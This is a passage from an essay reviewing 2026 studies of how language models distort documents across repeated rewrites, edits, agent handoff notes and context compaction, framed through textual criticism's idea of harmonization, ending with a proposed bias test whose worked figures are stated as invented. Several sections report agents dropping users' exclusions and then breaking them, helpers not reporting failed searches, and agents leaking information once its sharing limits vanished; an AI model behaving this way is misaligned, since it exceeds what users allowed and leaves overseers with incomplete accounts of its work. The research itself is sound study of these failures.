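Some of these changes could be harmonization. A model trained mostly on American text might change pounds to dollars because dollars are more familiar. To test this, an experimenter would have to start other chains with dollars and count how often dollars changed to pounds. Mohamed and colleagues measured only how much the output resembled the original and how many of its claims remained true. Their results show a loss of similarity, which random errors could produce as easily as a bias toward familiar wording.

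They also tested temperature, a setting that controls how often a program picks less probable tokens. At a temperature close to zero, where the program picks the most probable token nearly every time, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds through French and then held steady. At higher temperatures it kept falling, which suggests that random choices caused much of the loss.

### Newer models and the drift toward a usual level of certainty

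Scientific and medical writers use words such as "may" and "suggests" to show how strong their evidence is. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured whether models preserve the degree of certainty when they rewrite a sentence. They tested Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5.4-nano, a small Gemini 3.1 model, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B on 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini judged which version was more certain, without being told which was the original, and saw each pair in both orders. Its judgements matched the consensus of human readers better than the average individual reader's did.

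After a single rewrite, most of the models increased certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they reduced it. A hedged sentence has more room to become certain than an already certain one, so this ratio could partly reflect the choice of sentences. Belem and colleagues therefore compared equal numbers of the least and most certain sentences. On the scientific texts, four of the five models made 50 to 75 percent of the least certain sentences more certain, and 20 to 50 percent of the most certain ones less certain.

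This is close to the comparison needed to show harmonization, because it measures how often certainty rose and how often it fell, each relative to the opportunities for that change. The tendency wasn't universal, since GPT-5.4-nano was roughly balanced on scientific text and Llama 3.3 reduced certainty more often than it increased it in the radiology sentences. Larger models weren't consistently better. When rewriting findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56 percent and Claude 4.5 Haiku changed 75 percent, but the largest GPT-5.4 model did no better than the smallest.

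The researchers then had each model paraphrase its own output for five steps. On scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first step. On radiology sentences, the share worded with more certainty than the original kept growing, rising from 20 to 40 percent for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The share worded with less certainty hardly changed.

A model with fixed chances of change, like the two-reading chain, doesn't fit these figures well. If every radiology sentence had a 20 percent chance of becoming more certain at each step and never changed back, 67 percent would be more certain after five steps. Some sentences are probably much more likely to change than others, and later steps may undo some changes. A one-step error rate therefore predicts the result of a longer chain poorly, even when the direction of the drift is clear.

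Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used Gemini 3.0 Flash to run much longer chains of 100 steps each. They wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight with the same factual content, ranging from very hesitant to absurdly confident, and sent each through 100 separate chains. On a scale from 0 to 10, the texts began between 2.4 and 7.2 and ended close to 4.4. The hesitant texts became more assertive and the confident ones less so, and the gap between the extremes shrank from 4.81 points to 0.60.

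This is the clearest harmonization in any of these chains, because texts moved toward the same level of certainty from both sides. The model had no second document to agree with, so it was matching a general expectation about how such a text should sound. The result is also less alarming than a steady rise in certainty, because exaggerated claims became more moderate. But the experiment covered only one topic and one model, and part of the convergence could come from deletion, since a model that cuts "merely speculative" from one text and "irrefutable" from the other makes them more alike without adding anything.

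In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details, such as names, dates and percentages, from a 195-word news story about library renovations. An average of 8.8 remained after 100 steps, and most of the loss occurred in the first 20. The city's name survived in every chain, while hedged statements and quotations usually disappeared within a few steps. The final texts were about 50 words long, so the researchers conclude that the models deleted details instead of replacing them. Asking the model to rewrite the last version for a human reader recovered almost none of the lost details.

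Losing a hedge can be harmonization, unlike losing a percentage. If "the budget is likely to increase" becomes "the budget will increase", the retelling has changed what the councilman claimed. Similarly, a text that attributed three views on data privacy to different observers gradually became more impersonal and analytical, and the share of words such as "framework" and "pillars" rose from 3.4 to 5.9 percent. All three views may survive, but readers can no longer tell who holds them.

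Although readers remembered fewer facts from the transmitted versions than from the originals, they found the transmitted versions more credible and polished. Readers' confidence in a text is therefore a bad test of whether a chain has preserved its source.

Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem. Belem and colleagues found that always picking the most probable token changed certainty 9 to 20 percent more often in single rewrites, mostly by increasing it. In the translation chains, the same kind of setting had improved accuracy. The experiments used different tasks, but the contrast has a simple explanation. If a model gives "causes" a probability of 55 percent and "may cause" 45 percent, a program that picks wordings according to these probabilities will keep the hedge 45 percent of the time, while a program that always picks the most probable wording will never keep it. Removing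 randomness prevents accidental errors, but it also means the expected wording is chosen every time, even when it is only slightly more probable.

### Whether instructions create the fidelity

All of these results depend on what the researchers told the models to do. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) criticises many simulations of human behaviour on these grounds. PIMMUR stands for six conditions that such simulations should meet, including minimal control, which means that prompts shouldn't dictate the behaviour under study. One experiment it criticises is a 2025 telephone game in which Liu and colleagues (not the team behind *ConflictScore*) told models to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". The models' accuracy might show only that they followed the instruction.

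To test this, PIMMUR repeated the experiment with different instructions. One group of chains kept the original instructions, another had no instruction about accuracy, and the third had an instruction to be as inaccurate as possible. Each group had 100 chains, five for each of 20 texts, and GPT-3.5 retold the text 15 times in each chain. A program measured how similar in meaning each version was to the original text.

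Similarity fell significantly faster without the accuracy instruction than with it. The researchers found no significant difference between chains without the instruction and chains told to be inaccurate, and they conclude that the high fidelity in the earlier experiment came from its prompt. The first comparison supports this conclusion, but the second is weaker evidence because its p-value of 0.079 doesn't rule out a real difference. The experiment also used a model that was already several years old, and a similarity score can't show whether the changes moved toward any particular form.

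Whether the instruction is a flaw depends on the purpose of the experiment. A study of how models pass on rumours by default should leave it out, but a test of a pipeline that will carry medical notes should use the pipeline's real instructions, including any demand for accuracy. The same caution applies to prompts that encourage loss. Ghafouri and Ferrara told each model to share "the important parts" of the text, so the loss of 17 details is partly a result of that instruction.

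People also respond to what their audience wants. In the Vanishing Hitchhiker experiment, participants recalled stories better for a strict audience than for a lenient one. Mohamed and colleagues likewise found that translations preserved more of the facts when the prompts were more restrictive.

Belem and colleagues provide the best evidence of what instructions can do, because they measured the direction of changes in certainty as well as the amount. They told the models to preserve the meaning, then also not to add unsupported content, and finally not to alter the certainty. Only the last instruction made increases in certainty about as common as decreases, which largely removed the tendency to harmonize. Even with all three instructions, the models still changed the certainty in 40 percent of scientific paraphrases, down from 51 percent, and in 42 percent of news versions, down from 64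 percent.

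## Long editing jobs and notes passed between agents

In everyday work, people ask a model to edit the same document again and again, or one agent writes a handoff note for another agent to continue the job from. These jobs are chains, like rephrasing a text fifty times in a row, but they are more common. Often nobody compares the result with the original.

### Twenty edits to one document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduced DELEGATE-52, a test of whether models preserve a document through a long series of edits. It covers 52 kinds of work, including accounting, crystallography, subtitles and recipes, and uses real documents found online.

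Checking a complicated edit normally takes an expert. Laban and colleagues avoided needing one by pairing every edit with its exact reverse. In one pair, the model splits an organization's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense, then merges the files back into a single list in date order. A perfect model would return the original document. The model receives each instruction in a new session, along with related documents it doesn't need for the task. Ten of these round trips make 20 edits.

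A program then breaks the original and the result into meaningful parts and scores their similarity from 0 to 100. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40 percent and the tips for 20 percent. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but writing the 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms doesn't. The table shows six of the 19 models. A large failure is a drop of at least ten points in one round trip.

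| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4 |

After 20 edits, the best three models had lost an average of 25 percent, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Python code was the only kind of document that most models preserved almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 98 in just 11 of the 52 domains.

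These results date from April 2026. OpenAI has since released stronger models, such as GPT-6 Astra, so the figures probably overstate how much damage the best current models would do. Laban and colleagues note that scores had already risen quickly, from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, a model 16 months newer.

GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20, so a short test can be a poor guide to a long job. A typical run had several almost perfect round trips and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one. These large drops account for over 80 percent of the total loss for every model, but they don't show in the averages, which fall smoothly, as if every edit damaged a little of the text. Stronger models had fewer large drops, and had them later.

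The damage also depended on the conditions:

- With documents of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 after 20 edits. With documents of about 10,000 tokens, it scored 59.9.
- Taking away the unneeded documents raised GPT-5.4's score from 71.5 to 77.8.
- Giving four models tools for reading and writing files and running code lowered their scores by an average of 6 points, although the program that supplied the tools was a basic one.
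- Repeating the same pair of edits ten times did much less damage than rotating through different pairs, with final scores about 20 points higher.

The last result resembles the repeating cycles that researchers found in chains of paraphrases. A model that repeats the same edit seems to settle into a stable version, while each new kind of edit can introduce a new kind of error.

### Why corruption isn't the same as harmonization

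Laban and colleagues divided the damage into deletion, where part of the document is missing, and corruption, where it is present but wrong. For 38 of the domains, they counted elements such as ingredients or ledger entries and calculated, with the score on a scale from 0 to 1,

deletion = 1 − coverage,
corruption = coverage − score,

where coverage is the number of elements in the result divided by the number in the original, up to a maximum of 1. If a recipe goes from 20 ingredients to 18 and scores 0.7, coverage is 0.9, deletion accounts for 0.1 of the loss and corruption for 0.2.

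Deletion caused 70 to 73 percent of the damage for two of the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22 to 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Corruption makes up more of the stronger models' damage mainly because they delete much less. If the same shares hold for the whole benchmark, GPT-4o lost roughly 25 points to corruption and 60 to deletion, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost about 20 to corruption and 7 to deletion. The stronger models' remaining errors are harder to notice, because a document with the right number of entries looks complete.

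The division is also rough. If a model drops two ingredients and invents two others, the count stays the same and the whole loss appears as corruption. When Laban and colleagues labelled individual failures instead, deletions made up 28 to 43 percent of failures for every model, a much narrower range.

Corruption includes invented content, arithmetic mistakes, duplicated passages, broken formatting and entries in the wrong order. Most of these errors don't obviously move the text toward a more familiar version, as harmonization does. Changing the butter in a recipe from 200 grams to 800 makes it less like other recipes, which is the opposite of harmonization. A change from 800 to 200 could be harmonization. The score counts both as damage, and it may also penalize a model for correcting a mistake in the original.

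The size of the failures is another reason for caution. Harmonizing copyists mostly changed single words, whereas most of the loss here comes from sudden drops of ten points or more. A small change to an important value can lower the score by many points, but a model that misplaces half a ledger while merging files is more like a copyist who skipped a page than one who harmonized.

Laban and colleagues released the benchmark publicly, and a researcher who had the models' outputs could check them for harmonization. The researcher would align each result with its original, list every altered value and look for the source of the new one. The unneeded documents are possible sources. The accounts, for example, come with a list of standard account names, and a model that replaced an unusual category with a name from that list would have moved the text toward another source. The runs without extra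 documents provide a control, because changes that depend on those documents should not appear in them.

Such a reanalysis could find candidate cases but not establish a tendency. To do that, the researcher would need new runs in which the accounts already used the standard name, and would count how often the model replaced it with the unusual one. They would also need to save the document after every edit, because a round-trip score can't show which of the two edits caused the change.

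### What a 300-character note loses

An agent's notes may be harder to keep accurate than a document, because the agent has to decide what its successor needs to know. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested such notes in 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. In one game, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials, but the game doesn't explain this. The player must also press the buttons in the right order and within a few moves, or the game ends.

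All the names in the games are invented, so a model can't rely on anything it learned in training. A player gets up to five marks per game, called a life, and each new life has a different layout but the same rules. Memorizing a route is therefore useless, but learning a rule helps every later player. Liu also wrote a note for each game that explains all its rules in at most 300 characters. Every model did well with these notes, so a good handoff was possible within the length limit.

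Liu compared six conditions:

- **Solo:** an agent plays one life with no information.
- **Relay:** eight agents play one life each. Each receives a note of up to 300 characters from the previous agent, and writes its own from that note and the life it has just played.
- **Compaction relay:** the players again receive only a 300-character note, but whoever writes the note can read the full record of every earlier life.
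- **Record relay:** each new agent receives the full record instead of a note.
- **Memory:** a single agent plays all eight lives and remembers everything.
- **Oracle:** an agent plays one life with Liu's own note.

The main measure compares the average marks in lives five to eight:

share lost = (Memory − Relay) / (Memory − Solo).

GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, averaged 2.21 marks in Solo, 4.12 in Relay and 4.57 in Memory, so the relay lost 19 percent of what a single agent learned. For the other five models, the relay lost between 26 and 48 percent. For most of the models, the eighth agent in a relay did about as well as a single agent in its fourth life.

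To find the cause, Liu ran the other conditions for three models on the ten games where each model had lost the most. Neighbouring conditions differ in only one way, so the total loss divides into three parts.

| Model | Summarizing from the last note (marks) | Summarizing once | Changing agents | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.82 | 0.82 | −0.05 | 2.59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.08 | 0.72 | −0.49 | 1.31 |
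| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 2.03 |

Writing each note from the full record instead of the previous note recovered 70 percent of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol, 82 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 40 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. The figure for Astra is slightly inflated because new agents with the full record did better than the single agent with a memory, which makes the total loss smaller and the recovered share larger.

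The choice of games may also exaggerate the recovery. Liu picked the games where the relay had done worst compared with memory, and some of those bad results may have been chance, so almost any second attempt would have looked like an improvement. The result for GPT-6.1 Sol avoids this problem because it covers all 56 games. In that test, access to the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or about 61 percent.

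### Keeping a rule and discovering one

Liu also had a model check the notes against a list of each game's rules. The relays copied rules fairly well. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note also included it 89 percent of the time. A rule missing from one note appeared in the next only 14 percent of the time.

These two rates nearly explain the notes' overall quality. By the same formula as in the two-reading chain, the long-run share would be

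0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11) = 56 percent.

The first notes stated 30 percent of the rules correctly. At these fixed rates, that share should reach about 48 percent by the fifth note, and it reached 50 percent and stayed there. Later agents could add a rule because they had played the game themselves, whereas a model that only summarizes the last summary has no other source to draw on.

Liu attributes this to rules that take several lives to work out. An agent may see a lamp blink, not realize that the detail matters, and leave it out of the note. The next agent then can't compare that observation with its own. Consistent with this, GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing in games that its single agent solved within two lives, because one agent could discover the rules and write them down.

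Changing the instructions didn't solve the problem. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.65 marks in the ordinary relay, 1.98 when Liu told it to revise the previous note, and 1.57 when it had to list what was confirmed, ruled out and uncertain. Lengthening the note to 1,500 characters, which leaves room for observations that nobody understands yet, helped much more, raising the average to 3.83. A 300-character note written from the record averaged 3.47.

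The missing rule had never been in the text, so this loss is neither a copyist's omission nor, strictly, a harmonization. Some notes contained false rules, but the study didn't test whether these were more conventional than the true ones. The remedy does resemble good editorial practice. An editor who can consult an early manuscript doesn't rely on a copy of a copy, and the writer of the eighth note did better with the whole record than with the seventh note.

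### Rules that disappear from summaries of coding sessions

When an agent's working record approaches the limit of what the model can read at once, the agent may have to replace it with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions that included compaction. One model listed 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, and another judged whether the next summary preserved each one.

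The summaries kept 81 percent of them. They lost only 6.2 percent of feature requirements (what to build), but 35.9 percent of process instructions (how to work) and 36.8 percent of exclusions (what to leave alone). For example, a summary might keep a request for a search box but drop a request not to touch the login page.

Some of the missing instructions, such as a request to run a test before starting, may no longer have mattered. The exact rates also depend on the judge. When a model from a different family was the judge, the overall loss was 24.5 percent instead of 19. But the choice of judge is unlikely to explain all of a sixfold difference.

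Salle and colleagues suggest that a model preserves what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without knowing what is off limits. An agent that forgets a requested feature may also find traces of it in the code it has already written, but that code would contain no trace of an instruction not to change something.

Repeated compaction made the losses worse. In another experiment, agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules: don't copy the original code, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth was missing 1.93, even though the models were instructed to keep constraints. Results differed greatly between models, with GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries missing an average of 2.73 rules and Claude Opus 4.6's missing 0.51.

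A test of the finished work can completely miss the loss of rules during compaction. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction happened often or rarely, probably because they could reread their own files. Agents began breaking the rules before the first compaction, so the loss can't explain when the violations started.

Liu recommends keeping the full record outside the agent's working text and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. This was easy in the eight short games, but in a long coding session the record may be too big for the model to read at once, which is why compaction was necessary. Salle and colleagues tried saving the full record to a file that the agent could open later. Scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on one benchmark. They measured only task scores for this method, so saving the record might still have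 preserved more rules. But an agent that has forgotten a rule has little reason to search for it. A stored record is more likely to help if the program always checks the user's instructions in a new summary against the record before accepting the summary.

### Facts that lose their limits

Limits on sharing can get lost in much the same way when one agent hands work to another. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios about ordinary office work, such as scheduling, customer support and medical administration. Each begins with a conversation that contains facts the next agent needs and phrases that limit how to use or interpret those facts. For example, someone who has an appointment with an immigration lawyer might ask the agent not to mention it to the coordinator. Warnings such as "not confirmed" also count as limits.

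A model graded each fact and limiting phrase in the handoff as preserved (1), paraphrased (0.75), weakened (0.35) or absent (0). The baseline combines five formats, from an open-ended summary to a form with separate fields.

| Model | Limits, baseline | Limits, 40 words | Limits, 25 words | Facts, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.954 | 0.919 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.880 | 0.774 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
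| Qwen3-32B | 0.915 | 0.711 | 0.557 | 0.977 |

With plenty of space, the models kept most of the limits. When restricted to 25 words, they dropped between 25 and 39 percent of the limits but none of the necessary facts. Because 25 words is a severe restriction, the experiment shows what models drop first more clearly than how much they lose in an ordinary handoff.

Wang and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that models treat limits as background and facts as content. They changed the label on the limiting phrases from "context" to "instructions" but kept the wording the same. The survival score moved by at most about 0.07 in either direction, so the test didn't support the explanation.

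When a later agent received sensitive information without its limit, GPT-5-mini revealed it in all 48 tests and DeepSeek in 37. With an explicit limit, GPT-5-mini revealed it in two tests and DeepSeek in one. In a separate comparison, GPT-5-mini revealed the information 35 times out of 48 when the instruction in the note was to "use discretion", but only six times when the instruction was to consider not disclosing it. A summarizer that replaces a clear prohibition with a vague one therefore removes most of the protection, even if a reader might accept the two as paraphrases.

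Wang and colleagues also passed some handoffs through three agents. When each agent could retrieve only part of the previous handoff, the score for limits fell by a further 0.381 for GPT-5-mini and 0.277 for DeepSeek between the first and third agents. Leaks didn't always increase, because the later agents sometimes lost the secret as well as the rule about it. A pipeline can therefore appear to protect information that it has lost.

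When a summarizer drops a phrase such as "for the scheduler only", it leaves no visible gap, just as Greek copyists left none when they dropped small words. A summarizer has to leave some things out, but losing limits like this one far more often than facts is the sign of a problem.

Changing "for the scheduler only" to "for the whole team" could be harmonization, but dropping the limit isn't harmonization just because the resulting note looks more ordinary. Some weakened limits might be changes of the first kind, but at 25 words only 1 to 7 percent of limits were weakened, and many more were lost outright.

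### Failures that never reach the next agent

Some information is lost before a model can read it. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) studied an agent that searched computer logs for the cause of faults. The program running the agent cut off long search results at a fixed number of characters, which shortened 3,827 of 11,189 results. In a sample of the shortened results, a list near the beginning of the full text reached the model 99.3 percent of the time, and a list near the end 4.7 percent of the time.

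The loss depended entirely on position, as when a manuscript has lost its last pages, and involved no preference for familiar wording. An experimenter should therefore check that the model received the whole source before blaming it for an omission. The agent often found the answer another way. In a controlled test, it identified the faulty process in all 15 runs despite the cuts, though it made 28 to 43 percent more tool calls. An agent can thus give a correct final answer even when much of the evidence has been lost.

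Delegation can hide a failed search in a different way. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent that searched the web itself with an orchestrator, an agent that assigned each question to a helper. Both used the same model. The questions were about facts such as when a book was published or how fast a national economy grew. The orchestrator saw only the helper's final answer, not its searches or error messages.

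On questions about facts that predated the models' training cutoffs, the single agent answered 77 percent correctly, and an orchestrator that had to delegate did equally well. On newer facts, the single agent scored 75 percent and the orchestrator 66 percent. One likely reason is that helpers didn't always report failures. When a website refused access, single agents answered about 73 percent of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54 percent for orchestrators. A single agent that is refused access can try another site, but an orchestrator that gets no report of the refusal may send a new helper to the same page.

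Telling helpers to report inaccessible pages had mixed results. On questions about recent economic growth, it raised GPT-5's accuracy when it had to delegate from 35 to 44 percent, still far below the single agent's 89 percent. It lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, from 73 to 64 percent. By not reporting a failed search, the helper left out the state of the evidence rather than a variant reading, like an editor who prints a doubtful word without mentioning that the manuscript is damaged there.

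### When an agent substitutes the familiar answer

Two of these settings provide better candidates for harmonization, because the new text replaced something unusual with something more expected.

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, investigated a coding session in which an agent, the local model Qwen3.8-27B, rejected its own earlier solution after compaction. A user had complained that text copied from a terminal program contained stray spaces and line breaks. The agent's unusual solution was to intercept the program's own copying function and clean the text there. It later concluded that this was impossible and built a workaround.

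The researchers restarted the session many times from just before the compaction, changing only how they handled compaction. Without it, the agent followed its original plan in all 15 runs. With the program's default summary, which the model wrote itself, the agent followed the plan in 13 of 35 runs. With the researchers' own method, which kept the agent's visible statements word for word and in order, it did so in 24 of 35.

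The default summaries often stated the opposite of what the agent had concluded. Of 35 summaries, 26 stated flatly that the solution was impossible. In a later test with GPT-6.1 Terra, the agent abandoned the plan in all 20 runs with the default summary, and 16 of those summaries stated that no supported method existed. Some of the Qwen agents mistook the summary's claim for their own finding, and one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no official way to do it.

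This looks like harmonization to general expectation, since programs usually don't let an extension replace their internal functions. The agent had stated its decision only in its private reasoning, which the default method withheld from the summarizer. The summarizer was therefore more like a copyist who fills a hole in the exemplar with what he expects than one who changes a legible word. The agent's visible actions still contained clues to the plan. When the researchers kept those actions but blocked access to the earlier reasoning, the agent followed the plan in 40 of 70 runs.

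All these runs came from one session, so they show how reliably compaction disrupted this decision but not how often it disrupts decisions in general. The experiment also didn't test the reverse case, where the agent had correctly decided that something was impossible and the summary might present it as possible.

The search experiment gave a more direct example when Stojanovska and colleagues asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel that came out after GPT-5's training cutoff. GPT-5 told its helper to find the release year of Lord Huron's song with the same title. The helper correctly answered 2015, which was the wrong answer to the original question. For *The Calamity Club*, another new novel, GPT-5 asked its helper about a film. The helper found evidence of the book three times but still guessed 1913, and GPT-5 accepted it.

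The orchestrators' additions were much more reliable for books they could have known about. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified whether a title was a book, film or song, it was right 93 percent of the time for older books but only 6 percent for new ones. We would expect this if the model replaced an unfamiliar work with a familiar one of the same or a similar name. But the prompts didn't always say that the titles were books, so the orchestrator was often resolving an ambiguity rather than contradicting its source. A fair test would include "novel" in every question and count how often the model changed it to "song", then run the reverse test on little-known songs that share a title with a famous novel.

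Removing all assumptions would create other errors. For an older book called *Sebring*, the orchestrator added the correct author's name, which made it easier for the helper to find the right work. A better rule would be to pass on the user's exact question and label any additions as guesses.

An orchestrator could also reject a correct answer that conflicted with its training. One helper correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator rejected the date because it had learned 2022. This was rare, as orchestrators openly challenged only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of correct answers across all four models. In this experiment, therefore, a wrong assumption was more likely to cause harm through the question the orchestrator sent to the helper than through how it handled a correct reply.

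## A test for preferring the easier reading

Many experiments on models, including Resisting Correction, test for changes in only one direction. A researcher could measure changes in both directions using pairs of documents that differ in one detail. The design below is a proposal, and the results in its worked example are invented.

### Matched items

Each item is a short document with two versions that differ in only one detail. In the easy version, that detail agrees with a target of harmonization, and in the hard version it doesn't. The experimenter uses each version equally often so that, unlike in Wilson's counts, changes from hard to easy have as many opportunities to occur as changes from easy to hard.

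| Target | Easy version | Hard version | Why the easy version is easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another source | The fire officer gives 12 March | The fire officer gives 14 March | The assessor's report gives 12 March |
| Surrounding text | The third group travelled by bus | The third group travelled by ferry | The other five groups travelled by bus |
| General expectation | The library closes on Sundays | The library closes on Wednesdays | More libraries close on Sundays |

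A model might prefer "bus" because it is the more common word. The experimenter can cancel this preference by swapping the words in half of these items, so that five groups are on ferries and one is on a bus. The same swap works for the two dates but not for the library, where the expectation comes from training. The library items instead need two words that are about equally common.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), a method for finding omissions in summaries, provides useful rules for writing the two versions. It replaces one fact in a source with an alternative, for example changing "nearly three quarters" of primary schools to "nearly two thirds". The alternative must change the claim rather than reword it, keep the same type of meaning and grammatical form, and remain plausible in context. In a harmonization test, the hard version should be less plausible than the easy one but still possible.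 Otherwise, a model that changed it might only be correcting an obvious mistake.

### Sorting the outcomes

The model summarizes one version of the document in a new session. If the source says the library closes on Wednesdays, the summary could treat this detail in several ways.

| Summary | Category |
|---|---|
| "It closes on Wednesdays." | Kept |
| "It closes on Sundays." | Hard-to-easy change |
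| "It closes on Mondays." | Other error |
| "It closes one day a week," or no mention of closing | Omission |
| "It closes on Wednesdays, though this may be a mistake for Sundays." | Flagged doubt |

Omissions and flagged doubts each have a separate total because neither misreports the source. A flag should count only if it concerns the planted detail, so a general note that "some details may be inaccurate" would not count. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores warnings by the reason given, since a model can easily raise a warning for the wrong reason.

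Items with two sources need a more specific task than summarizing, because if a summary gives only 12 March, the model may have chosen the assessor's date without saying so. The tester should therefore ask what the officer reported and supply the assessor's report as background.

### The score and a worked case

The score is the difference between two rates:

score = (hard-to-easy changes / trials with the hard version) − (easy-to-hard changes / trials with the easy version).

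Suppose a model changes 18 of 100 hard details to the easy version and 3 of 100 easy details to the hard version. The score is 0.18 − 0.03 = 0.15. If the trials are independent, the approximate 95 percent interval is

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 / 100 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 100),

or about 0.07 to 0.23. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. A model that made random mistakes would choose the other version equally often in both directions and score about zero.

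If each item appears in both versions, the trials come in pairs, and the interval should take account of this. Let n be the number of items, b the number that changed only from hard to easy, and c the number that changed only from easy to hard. The margin is then

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

If 17 items changed only from hard to easy, 2 only from easy to hard and 1 in both directions, the interval is again about 0.07 to 0.23. In either case, the experiment needs 100 different items, because a hundred runs of the library item would show only how the model treats that item.

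A hundred items may be too few, because models often change details at much lower rates than in this example. If the true rates were 2 percent and 0.5 percent, the experimenter would need roughly 850 trials of each version to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result.

The experimenter should report both rates as well as the score, because a model with rates of 48 and 33 percent would also score 0.15 but would be a much worse summarizer. Each target of harmonization also needs its own score, because averages can hide effects in opposite directions. In *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (2026), one method for correcting a model that answers questions about images appeared to improve results by 19.57 percentage points. That figure was the average of a gain of 82.17 points when the question mentioned the ordinary answer first and a loss of 43.04 points when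 it mentioned the unusual answer first.

Omissions can also affect the result. Suppose the model in the worked case omitted 40 of the 100 hard details and 10 of the 100 easy ones. Among summaries that included the detail, the rates would be 18 of 60 and 3 of 90, and the difference would rise from 0.15 to 0.27. The higher figure describes what readers find in the summaries, but it compares different sets of items, because the model's omissions determine which items are counted. The score should use all the trials, with the figure for included details reported beside it.

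### Rating difficulty by surprisal and by human judgement

The experimenter needs evidence that the hard version really is harder. Surprisal provides one measure:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | context).

If a model gives "Sundays" a probability of 1/4 and "Wednesdays" 1/64, their surprisals are 2 and 6 bits. The gap of 4 bits means the model gives "Sundays" 16 times the probability of "Wednesdays".

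A program usually calculates surprisal for tokens, not whole words. Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* that researchers should state which unit they measure and over what stretch of text. For matched items, a sensible choice is to sum the surprisal of every token from the planted detail to the end of its sentence, because the detail also affects how predictable the following words are.

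These totals agree fairly well with human judgement. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) tested three models on pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The models, with and without instruction training, gave the more plausible sentence a higher probability in 71 to 82 percent of such pairs. Asking a model directly was less dependable. Mistral's accuracy on the same pairs ranged from 14 to 84 percent, depending on the question's wording and whether the model had instruction training.

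Surprisal can't show that a hard version is possible. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) compared unlikely sentences with impossible ones that contained a word related to the context. For example, "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" is unlikely, but replacing "explorer" with "brake" makes it impossible. All 35 models gave the impossible sentence a higher probability in roughly half or more of these English pairs, and larger models were often no better than smaller ones.

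People should therefore rate every item as well. They could answer three questions about each version:

- How likely is this in the real world, on a scale from 1 to 7?
- Could it happen at all?
- If you read this in a document, would you suspect a mistake?

The experimenter should ask about possibility separately because a likelihood scale can hide distinctions that people make. *Shades of Zero* (2025) reports that people could distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones but rated both as having almost no chance of happening. The question about mistakes comes closest to what editors mean by a harder reading. The experimenter should keep an item only if people consider both versions possible and their judgment of which is harder matches the surprisal ratings, which limits the test to fairly clear cases.

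### Examples from Homer and old Italian

In *HoLM*, Pavlopoulos, Sandell and colleagues (2024) scored every verse of the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey* for perplexity, a measure based on average surprisal, to help scholars find lines that someone might have added later. They scored the verses in each book with a simple model of letter sequences trained on the other 23 books of the same poem.

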